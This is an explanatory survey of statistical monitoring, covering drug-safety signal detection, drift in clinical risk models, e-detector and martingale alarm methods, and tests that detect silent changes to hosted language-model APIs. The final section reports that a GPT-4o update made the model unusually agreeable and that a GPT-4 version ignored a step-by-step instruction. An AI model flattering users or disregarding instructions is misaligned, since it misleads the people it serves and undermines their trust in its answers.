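A large database contains many drug-event pairs with almost no reports. If a pair has one report where 0.02 were expected, its ratio is 50, ten times the ratio for the 25 reports. But chance alone would produce at least one report in 2% of such pairs, so among 100,000 of them, about 2,000 would have a ratio of 50 or more.

Shrinkage pulls ratios based on little data towards one. The information component (IC) is the base-2 logarithm of observed over expected reports, so an IC of 1 means twice as many as expected and an IC of 2 means four times as many. For the invented drug, the expected number is 1,000 × 525/100,000, or 5.25, and the IC is log₂(25/5.25), or 2.25. A common version adds 0.5 to both numbers, which lowers it to about 2.1 and has a much larger effect on smaller counts:

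| Reports observed | Reports expected | IC without shrinkage | IC with shrinkage | Lower 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 5.6 | 1.5 | −2.3 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 25 | 5.25 | 2.25 | 2.15 | 1.5 |

The single report no longer ranks above the 25 reports, and its lower limit is far below zero, the value at which the observed and expected numbers of reports are equal.

The empirical Bayes method lets the database determine how strong the shrinkage should be. The analyst first fits a distribution to the ratios of all the pairs, then combines it with each pair's own count. With the simplest such distribution, a gamma distribution centred on one, the adjusted ratio is

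(observed + α) / (expected + α),

where α is large if most pairs have ratios close to one. Setting α to 0.5 gives the shrunken IC. If the database suggested an α of 2 instead, the single report's ratio would fall from 50 to 1.5, while the ratio for the 25 reports would fall only from 4.8 to 3.7. The usual version of the method, the multi-item gamma-Poisson shrinker, combines two gamma distributions so that a few pairs can have ratios far above the rest.

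### The usual thresholds and how well they work

Analysts flag a pair when its statistics pass a set of thresholds. Cutroneo and colleagues list the common ones:

| Measure | Threshold | Value for the invented drug |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | PRR at least 2, chi-square at least 4, at least 3 reports | 4.95, 72 and 25 |
| ROR | Lower 95% limit above 1, at least 3 or 5 reports | 3.4 and 25 |
| IC | Lower 95% limit above 0 | 1.5 |
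| Empirical Bayes | Lower 90% limit at least 2 | Depends on the rest of the database |

The choice of measure matters less than the choice of thresholds. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), different measures can perform about equally well with suitable thresholds. The guideline recommends reducing false alarms by requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio, because a real reaction may raise the risk only slightly.

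Candore, Monzon and colleagues, in *The impact of mandatory reporting of non-serious safety reports to EudraVigilance*, measured the effect on the European Union's database. They applied the ROR to serious reports and compared the flags with a reference list of 37,154 known reactions:

| Reactions sought | Minimum reports | Flags | True flags | Known reactions found | Flags that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
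| All on the list | 3 | 44,826 | 4,460 | 12.0% | 9.9% |
| All on the list | 5 | 29,527 | 4,028 | 10.8% | 13.6% |
| Found after marketing | 3 | 24,311 | 741 | 27.5% | 3.0% |
| Found after marketing | 5 | 16,083 | 682 | 25.3% | 4.2% |

The reactions found after marketing matter most, because surveillance exists to find them. The method found about a quarter of them, and roughly one flag in 33 was true. Raising the minimum from three reports to five removed 8,169 false flags but also 59 true ones, which supports the EMA's advice. That looks worthwhile for a reviewer with limited time, though some of the 59 could involve serious reactions.

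The detection rate for the full list is low mostly because fewer than a fifth of the listed reactions had even one serious report in the database. No threshold could have found the rest. Of the reactions with at least one such report, the rule with a minimum of three reports flagged 62%. The measured share of flags that were true may be an underestimate, because a real reaction not yet established would count as false.

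Regulators therefore use the flags to decide which reports to read first. Reviewers check whether the reaction is already on the drug's label, then read the case descriptions for timing, other illnesses and other medicines. The EMA also keeps a list of serious conditions that drugs often cause, and its reviewers look at reports of these regardless of the statistics, according to *Signal management*. After assessing a signal, the EMA's safety committee may do nothing, ask for a study, change the label or impose urgent restrictions.

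### Publicity, masking and duplicates

Stimulated reporting happens when news coverage or a regulator's warning prompts people to report an event they would otherwise have ignored. Suppose only 5 of the invented drug's 1,000 reports had mentioned the event, about the same share as for other drugs. If a news story then made people five times as likely to report it, there would be 25 such reports among 1,020, and the PRR would rise from 0.99 to 4.85 with no change in risk. The effect can spread to similar drugs. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of cerivastatin, a statin used to lower cholesterol. After its maker withdrew it because of muscle damage, reports of the same damage increased for other statins.

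Plotting the ratio over time can show whether it rose before or after the publicity. But a rise afterwards doesn't prove the new reports are wrong. RotaShield reports went from 15 to 112 in the months after the CDC's announcement, and all 112 infants had fallen ill before mid-August. Investigators confirmed 98 cases, and *Intussusception among recipients of rotavirus vaccine* (2001) found that 60 of those infants had fallen ill within a week of vaccination, compared with 7 to 16 expected by chance. Here the publicity mostly uncovered real cases that doctors had not reported.

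Masking has the opposite effect. Suppose a second drug has six reports of the event among its 1,000 reports. Compared with the 500 among 99,000 for other drugs, its PRR is only 1.2. But if 400 of those 500 came from a single product with 4,000 reports, leaving that product out would raise the second drug's PRR to 5.7, with a lower 95% limit of 2.5. Analysts who suspect masking repeat the calculation without the dominant product. They can also analyse age groups or regions separately. The EMA found that this improves detection in large international databases but may not in small ones.

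Duplicates arise when several people report the same patient, or when a manufacturer sends an updated version of an old report. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, a study of the FDA's drug-reaction database, removed 3.4 million of 21.6 million records for 2009 to 2025 because they shared a case number with another record. Matching case numbers cannot catch duplicates filed under different numbers, as when a patient's doctor and pharmacist open separate cases. If the threshold is three reports, one patient reported by three people is enough to meet it.

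### Why the ratio is not a risk

A PRR of 4.95 doesn't mean that the drug makes the event five times as likely. If people reported one case in ten, the 25 reports would represent 250 cases. The risk would be 1 in 4,000 if a million people took the drug and 1 in 40 if 10,000 did, but the PRR would be the same in both cases.

The ratio also depends on the drug's other side effects. If the drug also caused nausea, and this added 1,000 reports, the event's share would fall from 2.5% to 1.25% and the PRR would halve, although the risk of the event had not changed. A low ratio is therefore not evidence that a drug is safe, and comparing the ratios of two drugs doesn't show which is more dangerous.

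The disease a drug treats can also bias its reports. Diabetes raises the risk of pancreatitis, so diabetes drugs attract reports of pancreatitis whether or not they cause it. Comparing a drug only with others for the same disease reduces this bias, but it can hide a harm that the other drugs share. For example, a cancer drug that damages the heart may look normal beside other cancer drugs that do the same. Cutroneo and colleagues therefore advise starting with the whole database and using narrower comparisons as a check.

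Many researchers ignore these limits. Cutroneo and colleagues discuss a random sample of 100 published analyses, many of which overstated the evidence for causation or gave clinical advice. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* describes a 14-item checklist that 34 experts have since agreed on for reporting such analyses. The checklist does not cover how to conduct them, and *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* notes that its value in reducing false positives is still speculative.

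### Complaints about a software service

*Facial Skincare Adverse Event Atlas and Safety Signals From openFDA Cosmetic Reports* also applies disproportionality analysis to consumer complaints. Complaints about a software service, such as the AI model Claude, have the same weaknesses. Most dissatisfied users never complain, a popular post can prompt hundreds more to do so, and one person may complain in several places. An outage can also produce so many complaints about speed that they hide a rise in wrong answers.

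Drug-safety analysts normally look for a harm that stays constant, but a software provider can change its product without changing the name. The closest parallel in drug safety is a manufacturing fault. To detect such faults, the EMA suggests comparing a product's recent reports with earlier ones. It warns that a simple count of reports also rises when more people use the product, and that few studies have tested such methods.

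Someone outside the company can allow for growth in use by comparing each problem's share of complaints. If 60 of 1,200 earlier complaints were about ignored instructions and 30 of this month's 200 are, the share has tripled from 5% to 15%. Publicity about ignored instructions could also raise this share.

The provider can calculate complaint rates, because its logs can show how many sessions ran on each version. Suppose 40 complaints came from 200,000 sessions on an old version and 45 from 90,000 on a new one. The counts are similar, but the rates are 0.2 and 0.5 per 1,000 sessions. The logs don't show how likely an unhappy user is to complain. If the provider assigns versions at random and doesn't tell users which they have, that likelihood should be about equal in both groups and cancel out when the rates are compared. It may differ between versions after an announced release, because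 users are looking for faults.

Complaints also rarely include anything like a diagnosis. X-rays confirmed intussusception in all 15 infants in the first RotaShield reports, but a user who writes that the model has got worse may just have had a few unlucky runs. If the complaint includes the saved session and the provider still has the old version, engineers can run the same task many times on both versions and compare the failure rates.

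## Prediction models in use: sequential tests with few assumptions

Every week the US Veterans Health Administration scores its patients with a model that predicts their risk of dying or entering hospital within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, applied the model's formula to more than five million patients each December from 2016 to 2020 and treated the top-scoring tenth as high-risk. The share of this group who died or entered hospital within 90 days fell from 18.3% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2020. The model wrongly flagged 18,288 more people in 2020 than in 2016.

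| Scores from December | Outcome among all patients | Outcome among high-risk patients | Share of all outcomes that fell in the high-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% | 48% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 47% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% | 50% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% | 48% |

The last column hardly changes, so the model still ranked patients about as well as before. But fewer veterans died or entered hospital, so a rule that always flags a tenth of patients flagged more of them wrongly. The drop in deaths and admissions alone would have lowered 18.3% to about 14.5%. Kolla and colleagues associate the change with the COVID-19 pandemic, but about two-thirds of it had already appeared in the scores from December 2019. Most of the 90 days after those scores came before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals.

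A model's performance doesn't always change when the mix of patients does. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a model for blood cultures for a year from October 2021. The patients included 328 with COVID-19, a disease missing from the training data, but no measure of performance went outside its control limits.

### Why outcomes are hard to use

The Veterans Health Administration checks its scores against patients' outcomes over 90 days. It learns of a death on the fifth day almost at once, but it can count a patient as a survivor only after the full 90 days. Adding outcomes as they arrive therefore makes recent patients look sicker than they are, so it is safer to wait until a whole group has completed its 90 days.

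Inputs and alerts are available immediately, but they are harder to interpret. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients who triggered an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, rose from 9% to 21%. Alerts per day rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The model may have become less reliable, or the remaining patients may have been sicker.

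Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, distinguish three kinds of shift:

- covariate shift: the mix of patients changes, but patients with the same features have the same risk as before
- label shift: the outcome becomes more or less common, but patients who have it look the same as before
- concept shift: the same features now imply a different risk

The veterans' model looks mostly like a case of label shift. Changes in medical routine can also shift the inputs. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* found shifts at one hospital when doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, but none at two others from an upgrade to a more sensitive heart test.

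Predictions also change outcomes when people act on them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Suppose it predicts a 40% risk for each of 100 patients, and doctors treat them all and prevent half of the 40 expected cases. Only 20 patients then develop low blood pressure, so the model seems to overstate the risk by a factor of two. If an analyst lowers its predictions to 20% to match, doctors may treat fewer patients and the prevented cases will return.

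The opposite error is harder to notice. If doctors withhold treatment from patients who a model predicts will do badly, those patients will do badly and the model will look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can cause harm this way while its measured performance stays good. A decline in how well it separates patients who do well from those who do badly may even be a sign that it is helping them.

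One remedy is to measure performance only among patients who received standard care. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that this works if doctors' treatment choices are unrelated to risk among patients with the same recorded features. It also works if the bias in those choices stays constant, because a constant bias cancels out. But if doctors treat nearly everyone in the group for whom the model has deteriorated, the untreated patients provide little evidence of the deterioration.

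A hospital could instead hide the score for a few randomly chosen patients, which gives a clean comparison but withholds warnings that might have helped them. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that the hospital should first define the causal effect it wants to monitor, because the choice of effect determines whether it needs an experiment or can use ordinary records.

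### Betting against the baseline

Once reliable outcomes are available, the analyst needs an alarm rule. To use a CUSUM, the analyst has to model normal variation to set the threshold, and choose which shift to detect. Tests based on e-values need fewer assumptions. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most one if nothing has changed. It works like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one unit and bets that something has changed. If nothing has, no strategy gives an expected profit, and the chance of reaching 20 units is at most one in 20, since otherwise the average fortune would exceed one. A large fortune is therefore evidence of a change.

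Suppose a program fails on 10% of its runs and its operator wants to detect a rise to 20%. Each run multiplies the fortune by a likelihood ratio, as in the tests for Bristol and Shipman:

- a failure by 0.2/0.1 = 2
- a success by 0.8/0.9 = 8/9

At the baseline rate the average factor is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the gambler starts with one unit and never adds money, the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 20 units is at most 5%, however long monitoring continues. But the gambler's money gradually shrinks while results are good. After 100 runs with ten failures, one unit has shrunk to 0.026, so a later change will take longer to detect.

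Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by adding a new unit before every run:

M_t = (M_(t−1) + 1) L_t,

where M_0 = 0 and L_t is the factor for run t. The general definition of an e-detector is a non-negative statistic whose expected value, whenever monitoring stops, is at most the expected number of observations so far.

If nothing has changed, the gambler's average fortune cannot exceed the average amount paid in, which is one unit per run. An alarm sounds only when the fortune reaches the threshold A, so by then the gambler must have paid in at least A units on average. The mean number of runs until a false alarm is therefore at least A.

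With A = 1,000, M levels off near 8 during a long series of successes, and seven failures in a row would then trigger an alarm. If the failure rate rises to 20%, the logarithm of the fortune grows on average by

0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln(8/9) = 0.0444

per run. Since ln 1,000 is 6.91, an alarm takes about 155 runs to first order. This estimate follows only the unit added at the moment of the change, and the other units make the real average shorter. The guarantee is also fairly tight. If the failure rate stays at exactly 10%, the mean wait for a false alarm is between 1,000 and about 2,000 runs, because the last failure can at most double the fortune.

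*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that the chance of a false alarm within the first t observations is at most t/A. For the program, that is at most 5% over the first 50 runs. A long average run length does not by itself guarantee such a bound.

The bet suits a rise to 20% but not a small rise such as one to 14%, where the fortune has no tendency to grow. An operator who doesn't know how large the change will be can run detectors for 12%, 15%, 20% and 40% and average them, because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. If only one of the four grows, it must reach 4,000 for the average to reach 1,000, so detecting a rise to 20% takes about 31 more runs than with the 20% detector alone.

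Scores other than pass or fail work too. Both factors above come from the formula

L = 1 + λ(x − 0.1),

with x = 1 for a failure, x = 0 for a success and λ = 10/9. The same formula works for any harm score between 0 and 1 whose baseline mean is at most 0.1, whatever the shape of its distribution. The observations need not be independent, but the expected score of the next one, given everything seen so far, must not exceed the baseline mean.

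That mean usually comes from limited data. If the operator saw 30 failures in 300 baseline runs, the true rate could easily be 13%. Using 13% as the baseline keeps the guarantee valid in that case, but the first-order estimate of the wait to detect a shift to 20% rises from 155 runs to about 360.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the average score of a small calibration set. Its guarantee is only approximate, but 30 calibration examples were enough to control false alarms in the paper's experiments. The method can also change what it scores as data accumulate, which helps with text and images, where nobody can list every possible shift in advance. On three real datasets, including one from an AI tool that writes clinical notes, these adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones.

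Dandapanthula and Ramdas point out in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2026) that if a hospital monitors many models and none has changed, the first alarm is always false, however late it comes. They therefore let the limit on the false discovery rate grow in proportion to the expected monitoring time. For example, a limit of one in 10,000 per day keeps the rate at or below 10% if monitoring lasts 1,000 days on average.

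### Telling harmless shifts from harmful ones

An alarm is more useful if it shows what kind of shift has occurred. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) starts from the conformal martingale, a running measure of evidence that grows when new cases look unusual. The analyst keeps a calibration set of past cases and gives each case a strangeness score, such as the gap between prediction and outcome. The conformal p-value of a new case is the share of cases, counting the new one, that are at least as strange as it is.

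If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A gambler who expects small p-values can multiply the fortune by 1.5 − p after each case, a factor that averages 1 under exchangeability. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies the fortune by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. While the cases stay exchangeable, a fortune that starts at 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

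However, the fortune also grows after harmless changes. If a hospital begins to see younger patients whose risk of sepsis is easier to predict, its cases are no longer exchangeable although the model works well. WATCH therefore runs two martingales. One uses only the inputs. When it detects a shift, the other gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new patients. The two results together suggest a cause:

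| Martingale on inputs | Weighted martingale on errors | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | No signal | Harmless change in inputs |
| Signal | Signal | Inputs too different from the calibration data |
| No signal | Signal | Change in how outcomes depend on inputs |

In an experiment on medical spending, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after the 500th case. The model's prediction intervals, designed to contain 90% of outcomes, then contained a slightly larger share than before. The ordinary martingale still gave an alarm, but the weighted one did not.

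They also measured how long WATCH took to detect harmful changes, compared with tests that directly count how often the prediction intervals miss:

| Data | WATCH, 1% chance of any false alarm | Counting misses, same limit | WATCH, mean of 20,000 cases between false alarms | Counting misses, same mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
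| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH is more than three times as fast under the strict limit, but the advantage nearly disappears on two of the three datasets when both methods control only the average run length. An operator who can accept occasional false alarms has less reason to prefer WATCH for its speed. The diagnosis is also incomplete if a pandemic changes both the patients and the meaning of their symptoms, because two signals would then suggest only that the inputs had moved too far.

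*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) tests credit models that predict which borrowers will repay a mortgage early. When interest rates fall, more people refinance, but the model may still rank them correctly. To separate a change in the overall rate from a change in which borrowers repay early, Xu takes the number of early repayments as given and tests only which loans they were. If the model gives one loan twice the odds of another and exactly one of them is repaid early, it should be the first loan two times in three, whether early repayment is rare or common that month.

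Xu tested two models on American mortgages from January 2016 to August 2025, one retrained every year and one left unchanged. The monitor for the overall level raised an alarm for both models in January 2018. Another test, which checked whether the link between scores and outcomes had fallen below a preset limit, never raised an alarm. These results favour adjusting the predicted level before rebuilding the model. But a more sensitive test showed that the link had weakened in the unchanged model by April 2018 and strengthened in the retrained one by August 2019, so adjusting the level would not have corrected everything.

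### Checking only some of the outcomes

All these methods need outcomes, which may require an expert's time. Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, let a second model guess every outcome and have people check a random sample. If π is the probability of a check, a checked case has the factor

guess's factor + (true outcome's factor − guess's factor)/π,

and an unchecked case keeps the guess's factor.

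Suppose the second model predicts "success" for a run that failed, and π is 60%. The factor is 0.89 if nobody checks the run and 2.74 if someone does. The average is 2, which is what a failure should contribute, so wrong predictions do not bias the test. This requires random checks, so an operator who reviews only the runs that users complain about cannot correct the predictions this way.

Checking fewer cases requires smaller bets, because otherwise a wrong guess could push the fortune below zero. With factors of 2 and 8/9, people must check at least 56% of runs. With factors of 1.18 and 0.98, checking one run in five is enough. If the guesses were perfect, these smaller bets would detect a rise from 10% to 20% in about 410 runs at A = 1,000, and people would check about 80 of them. Using the larger bets and checking every run detects the same rise in about 155 runs, but people must check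 all of them. The method therefore suits systems where runs are cheap and plentiful but experts have little time to check them.

The false-alarm guarantee is stated in observations rather than days. If the operator enters 50 outcomes a week, a threshold of 1,000 gives an average of at least 20 weeks between false alarms, however late those outcomes arrive.

### Alarms in every run

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used such a monitor, a conformal martingale, to track the forecast errors of three pretrained models on five real data streams, including weather, electricity use and road traffic. Each system corrected its forecasts as new data arrived. The monitor gave an alarm in all 135 runs. With a false-alarm limit of 5%, it should have done so in at most about seven if the errors were exchangeable.

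They then fed the same p-values to e-detectors with thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Every run gave an alarm at every threshold. No run exceeded 52,117 steps, so at a threshold of 100,000, no more than about half of even the longest runs should have given an alarm. At 10,000, one type of e-detector gave a median of 320 alarms per run, when fewer than six were expected.

Real weather and traffic do change, so some of these alarms may have been correct, but two control experiments suggest that the monitoring set-up was the cause. When Han and Qu gave the martingale independent artificial scores, at most one run in 60 produced an alarm. When they ran the whole system on artificial data without drift, all 60 runs produced an alarm, because the system's errors were not exchangeable even though the data had not changed.

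Han and Qu did not isolate the cause, but two features of the set-up could be responsible. First, each forecast covered 96 steps and shared 95 of them with the next, so consecutive forecasts had similar errors. This autocorrelation is also a problem for factory charts. Second, the system kept adjusting itself in response to the errors that the martingale was monitoring.

E-detectors can handle dependent data, but only if each factor still has an expected value of at most one given the past. Suppose the program's failures come in clusters, so that the chance of another failure right after one is 50%. The expected factor after a failure is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 8/9, or 1.44, even if the long-run failure rate is still 10%. A higher threshold doesn't restore the guarantee. The veterans' model could have the same problem, because its 90-day windows overlap by 83 days from one week to the next.

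The false alarms were harmful because the system acted on them automatically. After each alarm, it partly reset its estimate of how uncertain its corrections were and let them change faster. During a difficult stretch of the weather data, new alarms came every five to ten steps, so the system never settled. At the worst step, one model's squared error was 12 times that of the same system without the monitor. With the other two models, the errors grew so large that all six runs had to stop.

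Han and Qu traced those failures to the partial reset, which caused them even without the other responses. Faster correction alone caused none. When each outcome arrived 96 steps late, no run failed, but the final error was 1.4 to 2.4 times that of the unmonitored system. The useful part of the design was a simple limit on how much one extreme error could alter the corrections. When Han and Qu corrupted 5% of the outcomes in one stream with isolated spikes, the error rose by 332% without this limit and by 15% with it.

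They recommend testing a monitor on data known to be stable before relying on its guarantee. The test should cover the whole system, since the martingale passed when they tested it only on artificial scores. They also found no method for responding to alarms that limits the damage from a false alarm. Until one exists, automatically retraining or resetting a model after an alarm carries the same risk of tampering as automatic adjustment in a factory.

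## Hosted language models that change without notice

Most software that uses a language model reaches it through an API, sending a prompt and the model's name to the provider. The provider runs the model on its own servers, and the customer sees only the reply. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) describes what can happen when a provider changes a model but not its name. In April 2025 a training update made OpenAI's GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, but the name stayed the same throughout, and researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not tell whether their findings still held.

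A date in a model's version name doesn't guarantee a fixed configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis recorded OpenAI's fingerprint field 69,600 times over two months for six model names. None of the names, including the dated ones, kept a fingerprint stable enough to identify a single configuration. A new fingerprint doesn't necessarily mean that the answers have changed, so customers have to test the answers themselves.

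### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

The best-known early test is by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, from Stanford and Berkeley. They gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT:

| Task for GPT-4 | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number, with an instruction to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
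| The same, without that instruction | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Code that runs and passes its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code after removing any surrounding text | 52% | 70% |
| Research questions answered through a simple agent | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The first version of the study tested GPT-4 on 500 prime numbers. Accuracy fell from 97.6% for the March version to 2.4% for the June version, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. A critical commentary, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". On this view, accuracy fell because GPT-4's usual guess had changed, not because it had lost an ability.

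The figures in the table come from a revised test with equal numbers of primes and composites, in which accuracy still fell. But the commentary had left out composites with a factor below 30, which make up about 19 in 20 composites in the range. The March version could apparently recognise many of these easy cases. The June version scored 51.1%, about what it would get by always answering "composite".

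The revised figures still support the commentary's main point, that the model's behavior had changed. The June version didn't follow the instruction to reason step by step, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. When the prompt left out that instruction, accuracy fell by only 8.6 points from March to June. The code had improved, but the June version wrapped it in formatting marks that stopped it from running. The agent's large gain was also partly due to formatting, because the March version had often answered in a format that the agent's software couldn't read.

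A change in a model's behavior can still break a product. A company that directly ran code written by GPT-4 would have seen most of its working programs fail in June, even though the code itself was better.

Chen and colleagues also measured ordinary variation, which many later studies skipped. On an opinion survey, two runs of the March version of GPT-3.5, an older model, disagreed on 2.8% of answers, and two runs of the June version disagreed on 7.0%. The March and June versions disagreed with each other on 27%. OpenAI offered the two versions as separate, dated snapshots, so the study shows how much an update can alter answers, but it did not measure changes made to a model under an unchanged name. Comparing only two dates also cannot show when a change happened.

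### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Running hundreds of test questions every hour is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use a much smaller probe. Some APIs return the log probabilities of the likeliest next tokens along with the reply. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a probability, so 50% becomes −0.69. The test has four steps:

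1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, with the log probabilities of the top 5 to 20 tokens.
2. Repeat this, for example ten times in an earlier period and ten times in a later one. If a token is missing from one response's list, give it the lowest value on that list.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period, take the absolute difference between the two averages, and average these differences over all the tokens.
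4. Pool the 20 responses, shuffle them into two random groups of ten, and repeat step 3. The p-value is the share of many such shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

Suppose three tokens average −0.50, −1.60 and −2.90 in the first period and −0.62, −1.45 and −2.75 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.15, which average 0.14. If three of 1,000 shuffles give an average of at least 0.14, the p-value is 0.003.

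The averaging is necessary because log probabilities vary between requests, mostly because batching changes how numbers are rounded. One token is enough because most modifications change all of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), which shifts its probabilities on almost any prompt. If a token's probability falls from 62% to 54%, the model will usually still output it, but its log probability will have fallen by 0.14.

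To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They trained some slightly further, removed weights from some and added random noise to others. One rival method used 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other, Model Equality Testing, compared samples of 50-token replies. The area under the curve is the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5.

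| Method | Area under the curve | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking has only a small overall lead over the algebra questions, and the intervals overlap. Its advantage is clearer for small changes. It reliably detected the removal of a thousandth of the weights, whereas the algebra questions needed the removal of about a sixteenth and Model Equality Testing about half. The methods also differ greatly in price, but the price covers only one sample per prompt each hour, so collecting ten samples before a change and ten after takes 20 hours.

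### 37 suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Each endpoint was one model served by one provider. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, at seven of the ten providers.

For these alarms, the paper replaced the p-value with a stricter rule. Each hour, the rule compared the latest 24 responses with the previous 24 and flagged a change only if the difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Because each window covered a full day, daily cycles in server load affected both equally. But nobody knows the rule's average run length when nothing has changed. The rule can also miss gradual drift, because its baseline moves along with the model. The paper suggests CUSUM charts as a possible improvement.

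Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because the study mostly monitored such models. But endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Azure also had changes at about a quarter of the rate of those at the other seven providers, with three in 11.3 endpoint-years of monitoring compared with 34 in 31.5. OpenAI's endpoints had none. This is compatible with the unstable fingerprints, since OpenAI may alter its servers without shifting the output enough to trigger such a strict rule.

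The providers did not help settle which alarms were real. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. At least one alarm probably came from a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text, because the probabilities stayed the same while the text of the tokens changed.

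The method also depends on the providers' cooperation. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for its GPT-4.1 models there, which makes a one-token probe impossible.

### Methods that need only the output text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without log probabilities. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely reply. At temperature 0, rounding noise decides which token the model returns, so repeated requests can get different answers. Even a slight change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time.

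The monitor finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It then samples each of these 50 times as a baseline. Each later check sends five border inputs three times each. If nothing has changed and each input has two equally likely answers, one prompt gives three identical answers a quarter of the time, but all five do so only about once in a thousand checks.

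On altered open-weight models, the method reached an area under the curve of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, at the same prices as before. The best competing text-only method reached 0.61 at that cost. The researchers then monitored 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, a provider that had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger model. Customers who read the notice would have known about the change, but their software would have kept using the old model's name.

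*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses the same prompts for every model. Each fingerprint takes 800 short requests. A program turns every reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The monitor then compares the distance between the new and baseline replies with the spread within each set. It calculates a p-value by shuffling, as in log-probability tracking, and combines successive results with e-values so weak evidence can add up. After an alarm, the latest fingerprint becomes the new baseline.

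In controlled tests, the first hourly fingerprint after a change was enough to detect a new model family, a new version, different serving software, or quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. Detecting a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints. In live monitoring, the provider Parasail confirmed that one alarm coincided with a hardware switch after a machine failed.

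The results for Kimi K2, an open-weight model, are harder to interpret. In November 2025 the endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, never triggered an alarm, while nearly every fingerprint of the same model at DeepInfra did. DeepInfra may have changed its service every few hours, or it may just have spread requests across machines that behave differently. Differences between machines would be common-cause variation, which a baseline from a single fingerprint understates, much as the ranges within groups of coils understated the variation between groups.

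All three methods compare an endpoint with its own past, so they cannot detect whether the provider was serving the wrong model from the start. For open-weight models, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares the endpoint with a trusted copy on the customer's own computer. The test scores one reply from the endpoint and many from the copy, then ranks the endpoint's reply among them. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The method also works when the provider substitutes another model for only part of the traffic, but the customer needs a computer that can run the model.

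### Change and harm

These tests check whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution. A repaired bug, a new graphics card or a damaged model can each change the distribution, so none of the tests shows whether a service has got worse.

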